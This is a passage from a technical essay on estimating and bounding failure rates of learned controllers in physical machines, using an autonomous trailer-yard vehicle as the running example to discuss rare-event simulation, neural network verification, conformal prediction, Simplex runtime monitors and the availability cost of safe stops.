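Smaller mistakes in the model can also distort the estimate. Suppose the vehicle fails only when a normally distributed sensor error is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens once in a million runs in simulation. If real errors are spread 10 percent more widely than simulated ones, the failure is almost eight times as common. Running 100 million simulations would reduce the statistical error to 10 percent, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of almost eight.

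O'Kelly and colleagues accept that a failure probability is meaningful only if one can estimate the ordinary distribution, and reply that an inaccurate model can still lead to dangerous scenarios. This is a good defence of falsification, because a developer who sees the simulated vehicle hit a flatbed can investigate without knowing how common flatbeds are. But it doesn't justify a probability estimate based on an inaccurate model, and it applies only to failures that the simulator can represent.

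Warner and colleagues treat their simulated errors as the worst that the sensor specification permits, which avoids the need to model real sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This would hold if only the size of each error mattered, but they calculate likelihood scores as if errors at successive time steps were independent, and real perception errors tend to persist. A slightly misaligned camera might place every vehicle half a metre too far to the left for an entire journey. Each error would be well within the specification, but the simulator would assign the sequence a likelihood of practically zero.

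A third reply is to measure how much the simulator leaves out. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 4 in 10,000 future situations at the depot will be of kinds missing from its log. If the simulator contains exactly the kinds in the log, the tester can pessimistically assume that the vehicle fails in every new kind of situation and add this share to the simulated failure probability. The total would be at least four times the vehicle's allowance of one failure in 10,000 situations. To support a claim of one in a million this way, the owner would need about 3 million logged situations, all of kinds the simulator contains. A fleet of 100 vehicles meets that many in five weeks, but it is hard to recognise an unfamiliar situation among 3 million, and a log from five weeks in summer would not include snow.

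The practitioners in the review by Song and colleagues are also concerned about the credibility of simulators. Five of them rated 12 open questions about testing, and simulator credibility scored 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, behind only two questions about end-to-end systems.

### Adding real trials

Testers can use real trials to correct a simulator if they run some of the same situations in both. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, call the system that is cheaper to test the proxy and the more expensive one the target. They use a few target results to learn how far to trust the proxy in each region of the scenario space, then choose further target tests that are likely to reveal failures and differ from earlier ones.

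In one experiment, the target was a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, and the proxy was a simulation of it. With 30 tests on the target, about 60 percent of the selected scenarios led to failures, compared with 50 percent for a competing method. Severe failures occurred in 20 percent of the selected scenarios and in none of the competing method's. These figures are averages of only two repetitions.

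The benefit of a proxy depends on how closely its results correlate with the target's. In theory, even unlimited proxy results can reduce the variance of an estimate only to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. In a test of object detection on real driving images and synthetic copies of them, the correlation was about 0.5, so the variance could fall by at most 25 percent. Using the proxy raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14 to 24 percent. In a test of motion planning, the correlation in the regions with failures was about 0.15, so the variance could fall by at most 2 percent, and the proxy hardly helped. A simulator can match reality well in ordinary driving but correlate poorly with it where failures happen, so testers should measure the correlation there.

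Parashar and colleagues look for failures but don't estimate their probability. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) estimates real-world performance. Before each real trial, its algorithm bets on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. It bets more when a collection of simulators predicts a large difference with little uncertainty. The final estimate is an average of the real results, weighted by the size of the bets. Because the simulators affect only the weights, the method is fairly tolerant of poor simulators.

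The method was tested on a robot arm that moved a bucket 102 millimetres. The reference value was the average positioning error over 119 real trials. Using samples of 30 of these trials, most versions of the method came closer to the reference than a plain average did, although a deliberately biased set of simulators gave no improvement. The reference was uncertain by 13 percent and came from the same trials as the samples.

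The method is unsuited to rare failures. If a tester records 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and all 30 trials succeed, any weighted average of the results is zero. Real trials can show that a simulator is inaccurate in common situations, but confirming a simulated failure probability of one in a million would take millions of trials.

### Failure durations from the same runs

The yard vehicle's contract limits failures by their length, which a simulator can easily measure. The tester lets each run continue past the first wrong decision until correct control returns, and records the time between the two. The estimated probability that a situation leads to a failure longer than t is then the average over all runs of I(x, t) · P(x) / Q(x), where I(x, t) is 1 if the run contains such a failure and 0 otherwise.

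In the flatbed example, suppose that 5 of the 95 failures last longer than the tolerated 1.6 seconds. Each has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated probability is 5 × 0.002 / 1,900, or about one in 190,000 situations. Over a year of 300,000 situations, the vehicle would have about 1.6 long silent failures, but the contract allows only one in 100 years. The estimate has a relative error of about 45 percent because it is based on only five long failures, but the vehicle still clearly exceeds the limit.

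A better vehicle would have too few long failures to count this way. Splitting suits this case because the tester can set thresholds on how long a failure has already lasted. The tester saves the simulation whenever a failure reaches 0.4 seconds, continues it several times with fresh random numbers, and does the same at 0.8 and 1.2 seconds. This works only if something random, such as sensor noise or the movement of other vehicles, affects how long the failure lasts.

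None of these simulation studies reports a distribution of failure durations. O'Kelly and colleagues end a run when the car crashes and score it by its most dangerous moment. Dietrich and colleagues require their quadrotor to reach a minimum height within one second and stay above it, but they record only whether it violates this requirement, not for how long. Warner and colleagues come closest, with timings for the nine collisions that the diffusion model caused. In these, the time to collision first fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. In four of the nine, the truck reached a point, on average 0.23 seconds before impact, where even its hardest braking could not prevent the collision. These figures show how much time a safety mechanism would have to react, but not how long the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position would have stayed wrong without a collision.

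A simulator of the vehicle and the yard cannot show how long a stopped vehicle waits for help. That depends on how quickly a remote operator answers and how far a yard worker has to walk, so the tester has to take waiting times from the depot's records and add them to the simulated times.

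## Bounds from proof and from calibration data

A formal proof can cover every point in a region of inputs, including situations nobody thought to simulate, whereas ten million simulated runs test only ten million points. But the proof establishes only that a specified property holds for a specified set of inputs. If the property concerns what the machine does over time, the proof also needs a model of the process. If a trailer moves differently from the model, for example, the proof does not cover it.

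### Propagating bounds through a network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Imagine that a very small network steers the yard vehicle in reverse. Its input x is the size of the trailer's angle in degrees, and it has two neurons, a and b:

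a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 5)

steering = a − b

The owner wants a proof that the steering command is between 0 and 5 degrees for every angle from 0 to 10. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Neuron a is between 0 and 10 and neuron b is between 0 and 5, so the steering is between −5 and 10. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper bound of 10 combines the largest a with the smallest b, although no single angle produces both.

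Verification tools get tighter results by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x. Neuron b is at least x − 5 and, for these angles, at most x/2. Since a equals x, the steering is at most x − (x − 5), which is 5, and at least x − x/2, which is never negative. This proves the property for every angle between 0 and 10.

In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate from layer to layer. The tool then splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether a chosen neuron's total is positive. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. But splitting on n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

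### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

Before 2017, specialised tools could verify networks with about 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. Katz and colleagues studied the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, which gives up to 10⁹⁰ cases to check. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets neuron values temporarily violate the ReLU rule, corrects them one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when necessary. They used it to prove that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

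ACAS Xu has been a standard test ever since, and is one of the benchmarks described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 186 problems pairs a network with a property. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47.

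The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the whole main track.

| Problem set | Weights in the network | What the inputs describe | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 flight quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
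| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 numbers | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 numbers | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 numbers | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In 2025 the National Academies objected that formal methods certify networks only against very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks. The VGG-16 result weakens the second objection but not the first. Its proofs cover small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, whereas a worker stepping out from behind a trailer changes the image far more. Network size is also a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, since the tool could not prove any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks.

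The property one would like to prove is hard even to state, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain an end-on flatbed. The taxiing benchmark avoids this problem by joining the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and two that vary the surroundings. The proof then covers every image the second network can generate, but it doesn't cover flatbeds if that network never generates one.

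### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

The steering proof limits one command, but the owner wants to know whether the trailer jackknifes. Engineers can check this with reachability analysis, which follows a set of states through the control loop. At each step, it computes all the commands the controller could give for those states, then uses the process model to compute all possible next states.

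An uncorrected trailer angle grows by 10 percent per decision. If each degree of steering takes off 0.3 degrees, then

next angle = 1.1 · angle − 0.3 · steering

For angles up to 5 degrees, the network's steering equals the angle, so the angle shrinks by a fifth at each step. A manoeuvre that starts at 4 degrees is below half a degree after ten steps. A crude analysis treats the angle and the steering as separate ranges, each from 0 to 4 degrees. It therefore allows for an angle of 4 degrees with no steering, and its upper bound on the angle grows by 10 percent per step. By the tenth step it can no longer rule out a jackknife. To avoid this, reachability tools keep track of how the command depends on the state, as the straight-line bounds do.

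Following the set for ten steps covers only one second. For a proof without a time limit, the analyst looks for an invariant set, which the machine can't leave once inside. If bumps add at most 0.4 degrees per step, an angle of at most 4 degrees will be at most 0.8 · 4 + 0.4 = 3.6 degrees at the next step. An angle that starts within 4 degrees therefore stays within 4 degrees as long as the model is right. The calculation still works if a slippery surface raises the growth to 20 percent per step. At 25 percent it fails, and a run of bad bumps could push the angle past 5 degrees, where the steering reaches its maximum and the trailer can jackknife.

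The last two rows of the competition table are proofs of this kind. Each combines the controller and the process model into one network, so that an ordinary verification tool can check the whole loop. These networks have at most about 4,000 weights, compared with VGG-16's 138 million. In the quadrotor benchmark, the process model is a small trained network that approximates the real motion, so the proof applies to the approximation.

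In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the prototype ACAS Xu networks over complete encounters rather than single decisions. They found encounters that end in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

### Turning a proved region into a failure rate

A contract needs a failure rate, and a proof yields one only with the help of the operational profile. If R is the region that the proof covers, every failure either begins outside R or happens inside it in spite of the proof:

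P(failure) ≤ P(outside R) + P(inside R, but fails anyway)

One network in the competition report classifies small photographs of ten kinds of object and gets 83.5 percent of 10,000 test images right. For 66.0 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays right if no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. The failure rate under the worst such changes is therefore at most 34.0 percent on these images. For 6.6 percent, the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds, so the true rate could be as low as 27.4 percent. Both rates are thousands of times the yard vehicle's allowance of one failure in 10,000 situations.

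Proofs are more useful for small controllers with few inputs. Suppose one reversing manoeuvre in 1,000 takes the trailer outside the region covered by the proof, usually because of ice. If the owner counts every exit as a failure, the bound is one in 1,000. If tests on ice show that at most one exit in 100 ends in a jackknife, the bound falls to one in 100,000. A log of 100,000 manoeuvres should contain about 100 exits, which is enough to measure the exit rate well, but at most about one jackknife.

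When the log contains no exits, the rule of three still applies, and a proof doesn't shorten that test. A proof helps because the vehicle can measure the trailer's angle and the grip of its tyres, and can stop when either leaves the proved range. It has no such measurement to detect that it has mistaken a flatbed for open road.

The second term in the sum, the residual failure probability inside the region, would be zero if the model, the arithmetic and the verification tool were perfect. Dietrich and colleagues deliberately made the model wrong. For their cruise-control test, they took a set of starting conditions that is safe if the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that brakes at only 3. They measured a failure probability of 0.85 percent inside this region, which is safe under the simpler model. They gave every starting condition in the region the same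 probability, so the rate in real traffic could be higher or lower.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. In an example from the competition, α,β-CROWN proved that the property held in 34 of 50 cruise-control problems, while two other tools submitted counterexamples to 17, so at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither side. Their rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the required value by up to 0.0001, but don't treat an opposing proof as wrong. Developers can avoid such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than the controller needs.

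The tools also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, though only one from the winner. These counts include faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate the risk to anyone relying only on the proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof in a form an independent program can check.

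### Choosing settings from sampled scenarios

Statistical guarantees replace the process model with recorded data. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, is a way to choose a controller's settings. The designer collects N independent situations and picks the cheapest settings that are safe in all of them. The theory then limits the probability ε that these settings are unsafe in a new situation. It requires the problem to be convex, which means among other things that any blend of two safe choices is also safe. With d adjustable settings and an accepted chance β that the guarantee is wrong, a sufficient number of situations is

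N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

For five settings, an ε of one in 10,000 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 160,000 situations, a little over six months' work for one yard vehicle. An exact calculation reduces it to about 91,500. With a single setting, the exact answer is about 30,000, the same as the rule of three gives. The additional situations are needed because the data are used to choose the settings as well as to test them.

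The method suits setting a speed limit or a following distance, but not training a neural network. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, for which the formula would require 260 million situations, and training a network isn't a convex problem.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can attach an error margin to any predictor, including a large neural network. The yard vehicle might predict where a worker on foot will be one second later. The developer tests the predictor on 999 recorded cases not used in training and sorts the errors by size. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the vehicle draws a circle of that radius, called the prediction set, around each new prediction.

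The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the 999 recorded cases and the new one are equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the circle contains the worker with probability 990/1,000, or 99 percent. This holds even if the predictor is bad, but the circle is then larger. Because the method treats the network as a black box, it also works on networks that are too large for a proof. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, offers it for such networks, though the guarantee is probabilistic rather than certain.

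The 99 percent is marginal coverage, an average over all cases. Suppose it snows at the depot for 50 of the year's 5,000 working hours, all in one spell in January, and the circle always misses the worker in snow and never in other weather. About ten of 999 cases drawn at random from the year will be snowy, and they will have the largest errors, so the 990th smallest error is close to the largest error in ordinary weather. The guarantee is correct, because a decision picked at random from the year has a 99 percent chance of being covered. But all 1.8 million misses happen in snow, in one unbroken run of 50 working hours. Exchangeability holds for random draws from the year but not for the vehicle's successive decisions.

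**Coverage by group.** One remedy is to calibrate each class separately, with one radius for snow and another for dry weather. A 99 percent guarantee for a class needs at least 99 recorded examples of it, because with fewer, even the largest recorded error isn't a large enough radius. The yard vehicle meets 99 flatbeds in about four months. To match the contract's limit on long silent failures, it would need 99,999, far more than one vehicle could collect. The vehicle must also recognise the class before it can use the right radius, so separate calibration doesn't help with a flatbed it hasn't noticed.

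Dividing inputs into finer classes eventually leaves too little data in each. In 2021 Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous inputs, such as camera images, no method can guarantee coverage at every individual input without further assumptions, unless its prediction sets are uselessly large. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès later showed how to guarantee coverage for several overlapping groups at once, such as scenes with flatbeds and scenes at dusk, provided someone lists the groups.

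Conformal prediction can cover a whole manoeuvre if the developer treats each recorded manoeuvre as a single case and scores it by its largest error. A 99 percent guarantee then means that the prediction error stays within the margin at every step in 99 manoeuvres out of 100. In 2023, Lars Lindemann and colleagues used conformal prediction in a controller that kept a simulated car out of the regions that pedestrians at a busy junction might enter. They calibrated the margins on recorded trajectories. Such a guarantee holds only if pedestrians move around the car as they did in the recordings, but a more cautious car may change how people cross in front of it. The guarantee also does not limit the error in the remaining manoeuvre, where the prediction can be wrong at every step.

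### Adapting after each miss

When conditions change in a known way, the developer can correct the calibration. If flatbeds become twice as common, for example, the recorded flatbeds can count double. Often nobody knows how conditions have changed. For this case Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the margin after every prediction. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the rate that the method aims for at step t, the update is

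αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next set. A success raises αₜ slightly, which narrows it. Whatever the data, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ · T)

With a target of 1 percent, a starting value of 1 percent and their step size of 0.005, this bound is 199/T. After an hour at 10 decisions a second, the miss rate is at most 1.55 percent. Their proof also implies a tighter upper limit for this case, because the number of misses never exceeds 1 percent of the steps by more than three.

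They tested the method on the volatility of share prices, with a target of 10 percent misses. Its coverage, averaged over 500 trading days at a time, varied about as much as chance alone would produce, while a fixed margin failed badly for some shares, such as Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one, because it applies only to the average over the stream of data. An average over 500 days can also hide a run of misses lasting several weeks.

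### The longest run of misses

The update rule does limit the length of a run. Each miss lowers αₜ by γ(1 − α), and once αₜ is below zero the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the next prediction can't miss. A run that begins at αₜ therefore has at most

⌊αₜ / (γ(1 − α))⌋ + 1

misses, where the brackets mean rounding down. The table applies this to the yard vehicle, with a 1 percent target and a step size of 0.005.

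| αₜ when the run begins | Time without a miss needed to reach it from 1% | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 3 decisions (0.3 seconds) |
| 10% | 3 minutes | 21 decisions (2.1 seconds) |
| 50% | 16 minutes | 102 decisions (10.2 seconds) |
| 100% | 33 minutes | 203 decisions (20.3 seconds) |

If a miss is as harmful as a wrong steering decision, the reversing vehicle can tolerate 16 misses in a row. The method guarantees that runs stay within this limit after a normal stretch, but not after three easy minutes, for instance when the only worker in view was standing still. The margin shrinks during an easy period, so the vehicle has the least protection when something unexpected ends that period. A developer can prevent this by capping αₜ at 7.9 percent, which limits every run to 16 misses without weakening the upper limit on their total number. A step size ten times larger would also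 shorten the longest run, to 21 misses, but a single miss from the 1 percent setting would then leave the vehicle with an unlimited prediction set for about eight seconds.

These figures assume that the vehicle detects each miss immediately. The vehicle can check a prediction for one second ahead only ten decisions later, so a run that would have ended after three misses can reach about 13. With predictions two seconds ahead, it can reach about 23, more than the trailer tolerates. In a silent failure, the vehicle may never detect the miss. If it classifies a flatbed as open road and nothing corrects the error, it records a success and narrows its margin.

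When the vehicle does detect its misses, the method ends the run of misses by expanding the prediction set for the worker's position to the entire yard. Three misses from the 1 percent setting make αₜ slightly negative, and the set stays that large for the almost ten seconds αₜ takes to climb back to zero. During that time, a controller that must keep clear of everywhere the worker might be has to stop. If the predictor is still useless when αₜ reaches zero, it misses once more and the set covers the whole yard for the next 99 decisions. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the vehicle stopped and one miss in every 100 decisions, which is exactly the 99 percent coverage the method guarantees.

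## Monitors, fallbacks and the price in availability

A vehicle can meet its coverage guarantee by standing still whenever its predictions are poor, but it moves no trailers while it is stopped. Every safeguard that works by stopping the vehicle reduces availability in this way. Such a safeguard consists of a monitor, which checks the controller at run time and determines whether it may act, and a fallback, which takes over when the monitor blocks the controller.

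### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which pairs an unverifiable complex controller with a verified simple one. Lui Sha set out the reasoning in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the simple one and gains the features of the complex one.

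Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with an example about sorting a list. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. The fast program runs first and may only rearrange the items. A small verified routine then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

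A steering command is harder to check because there is often no known right answer to compare it with. Sha's solution is for the monitor to reject any command that might take the machine out of the region from which the simple controller can still recover. The monitor accepts any other command, regardless of its quality.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adapted the design to neural controllers. In one of their examples, the simple controller just brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the vehicle can recover as long as the nearest obstacle is further away than that. If the yard vehicle drives forward at 3 metres a second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 3 metres. At each of its ten decisions a second:

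1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the vehicle by the next decision.
3. If the vehicle could still brake in time from there, it carries out the command.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

At constant speed the vehicle covers 0.3 metres per decision, so the monitor switches when an obstacle is about 3.3 metres away. If the process is not fully predictable, the monitor can compute every state the vehicle might reach in one step and switch if any of them is unrecoverable. A real vehicle also needs room for delays, so *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) adds the distance covered before the brakes act, plus a safety margin. For a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second, these additions raise the required distance from 0.45 to 0.95 metres.

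A monitor interrupts the learned controller less often if it waits as long as is safe before switching to the fallback. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a neural network controlled a model of a microgrid, a small local power grid. The monitor switched only shortly before a violation of the safety limits would have become unavoidable, and the limits held even under adversarial attacks on the neural network's inputs.

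Engineers do not always have to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof, which allows the fallback to be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

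The two controllers need not do the same job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, but what the fallback can do determines whether a switch to it counts as downtime. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll and a pull. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, so the aircraft can keep flying on its fallback. The yard vehicle's fallback is a brake, which cannot move trailers, so every switch to it is a safe stop.

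### When the learned controller gets control back

In the original Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. For the yard vehicle, this would mean that every false alarm led to a call for help. Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for switching back.

The rule for returning control to the learned controller has to be stricter than the opposite of the rule for taking it away. Suppose the vehicle has braked to a stop two metres behind a parked trailer. Its braking distance is now zero, so it is in a recoverable state. If that were enough to return control, the learned controller would immediately drive forward and trigger the brake again.

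Phan and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for the next T steps and return control to it only if no new switch would occur. Or the monitor can wait until the vehicle's state is at least a distance ε from every state that would trigger a switch. (Their formula for the second rule measures the distance to the farthest such state, but the rule needs the nearest.) They stress that the choice does not affect safety, and in their experiments the exact values of T and ε made little difference.

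The choice affects how long each interruption lasts. Under the look-ahead rule, the vehicle stays stopped until the scene changes or a person intervenes. Unless someone intervenes, the length of each stop depends on how long the scene that caused it lasts.

Phan and colleagues also propose retraining the learned controller while the simple one is in charge. The learned controller keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and training penalises the unrecoverable ones. They tested the penalty on a pole-balancing task with two learning algorithms. In another version of the training, the simple controller's action replaced each unrecoverable one, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. Policies trained with replacements attempted an unrecoverable action from all 1,000 starting positions, while policies trained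 with the penalty never attempted one. A learned controller may therefore come to depend on the simple controller's corrections if it is trained with them.

Each retraining in the yard would also create a new version of the controller with no operating record. The Simplex guarantee would still hold, because it depends only on the simple controller and the monitor, but earlier evidence about how well the vehicle recognises trailers would no longer apply.

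### Trailers that perception misses

Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the system. If the yard vehicle's perception system mistakes a flatbed seen end-on for open road, every command passes the braking test until the collision. Simplex therefore protects against bad decisions only when the vehicle perceives the yard correctly.

Or describes how such a failure can pass several checks in a warehouse. An out-of-date map shows an aisle as clear, so the planner proposes a shortcut through it. A filter for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed. The system lacks a check on whether the robot's information about the aisle is reliable enough to act on.

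One remedy is a separate sensor with simple software, such as a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for anything solid in its path. But a flatbed seen end-on is a thin horizontal edge, so a scanner mounted at the wrong height could miss it too. The other remedy is a monitor that checks the camera image and stops the vehicle when the scene looks unfamiliar.

### Nine useful stops in 590

The yard vehicle encounters flatbeds in 100 of every 100,000 situations, and it would fail in 10 of those 100. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of flatbeds and 0.5 percent of ordinary situations, and the vehicle makes a safe stop after each flag.

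| | Situations | Stops | Failures prevented | Silent failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatbeds | 100 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Everything else | 99,900 | 500 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100,000 | 590 | 9 | 1 |

The monitor prevents nine failures in ten, but 581 of its 590 stops are unnecessary. At one new situation a minute, 100,000 situations take 100,000 minutes. If each stop lasts 30 seconds, the stops take up 295 minutes, or about 0.3 percent of the time. The 99.99 percent availability target allows 10 minutes of downtime, so the stops alone take about thirty times the allowed amount.

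Most of the unnecessary stops come from ordinary situations because those situations are so common. Removing all 500 of these stops would still leave the 90 stops for flatbeds, which take 45 minutes, or 4.5 times the budget. They take that long because the vehicle stops for 81 flatbeds it would have handled correctly. All 590 stops would fit into the 10-minute budget only if each lasted about one second.

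### A model with four states

The vehicle is always in one of four states: working, failing silently, standing in a safe stop, or receiving human help. Engineers can model its movement between these states with a Markov chain, in which each change of state has a constant rate. The rates below assume that a silent failure lasts a minute on average and that nine stops in ten end by themselves.

| From | To | Symbol | Rate per minute |
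|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Silent failure | a | 0.00001 |
| Working | Safe stop | b | 0.0059 |
| Silent failure | Working | c | 1 |
| Safe stop | Working | d | 4.5 |
| Safe stop | Human help | e | 0.5 |
| Human help | Working | f | 1/3 |

In the long run the vehicle must enter each state as often as it leaves it. If W, F, S and H are the shares of time spent in the four states, then

F · c = W · a

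S · (d + e) = W · b

H · f = S · e

The four shares add up to one, so the availability is

A = W = 1 / (1 + a/c + (b / (d + e)) · (1 + e/f))

and silent failures begin at a rate of a · A per minute. With these numbers, availability is 99.70 percent, and the vehicle has about three silent failures in a working year. Without the monitor, b is zero and a is ten times as large, which gives an availability of 99.99 percent and 30 silent failures a year.

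A stop lasts 12 seconds on average before it ends or a person takes over, and the person then needs three minutes. Although only one stop in ten needs help, this help accounts for 60 percent of the stopped time. (If several vehicles have to queue for the same helper, f falls and the share rises.)

As before, availability depends only on the average durations, but the contract also limits long stops. If the waits are exponentially distributed, about 80 stops a year last longer than 2.5 minutes, but the contract allows only one.

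The model so far leaves out what happens after a silent failure, so in it the monitor can only reduce availability. Suppose that one silent failure in ten leads the owner to withdraw the vehicle for a week, or 96 working hours. Without the monitor, there are three withdrawals a year, which add up to 288 hours of downtime. With the monitor, there is about one every three years, which averages 29 hours a year, and the stops add another 15, so the monitored vehicle is much more available. The monitor still increases availability overall as long as more than about one silent failure in 180 leads to a withdrawal.

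Software engineers face this trade-off with programs that slow down or become unstable the longer they run. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2015) uses an established model, also with four states: robust, likely to fail, failed and restarting. Planned restarts cause much less downtime than the reboot after a failure, but they don't correct a trained model's mistakes.

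### Moving the threshold

A monitor usually gives each situation a score and stops the vehicle when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more flatbeds and causes more false alarms. To see how fast the price rises, suppose the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that flatbeds score 3.9 standard deviations higher on average than ordinary situations. This fits the 90 percent and 0.5 percent assumed above. Per 100,000 situations:

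| Flatbeds flagged | Ordinary situations flagged | Silent failures left | Share of time stopped | Extra stops per additional failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 8 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 0.03% | 12 |
| 70% | 43 | 3 | 0.06% | 29 |
| 90% | 500 | 1 | 0.3% | 240 |
| 99% | 6,300 | 0.1 | 3% | 6,400 |
| 99.9% | 22,000 | 0.01 | 10% | 180,000 |

Only the first row fits the 99.99 percent budget, and it prevents only two failures in ten. Raising the share of failures prevented from 70 to 90 percent requires two hours of stopping for each additional failure prevented, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent requires more than two days for each. The owner should lower the threshold only as long as a silent failure does more harm than the stops needed to prevent it.

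Real scores seldom follow a normal distribution that far from the average, so the last rows should not be taken literally. The threshold is also hard to set in advance, because a developer with few recordings of flatbeds can't measure what share of them the monitor flags. False alarms are much easier to measure, since any ordinary week provides thousands of situations.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

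The monitor in this example detects flatbeds rather than the model's failures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three things a monitor can check for. It can check whether the machine is inside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. If the vehicle is not supposed to work in frost, this may need only a thermometer. The monitor can also look for out-of-distribution inputs, such as the flatbed, or for inputs on which this particular model goes wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope.

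Researchers have mostly studied the second kind, hoping it can substitute for the third. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested whether it can in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and used two types of neural network, for a total of 54 combinations. Some of the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had never learned. Others were too bright, blurred or coarse, or had adversarial changes. The team then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one.

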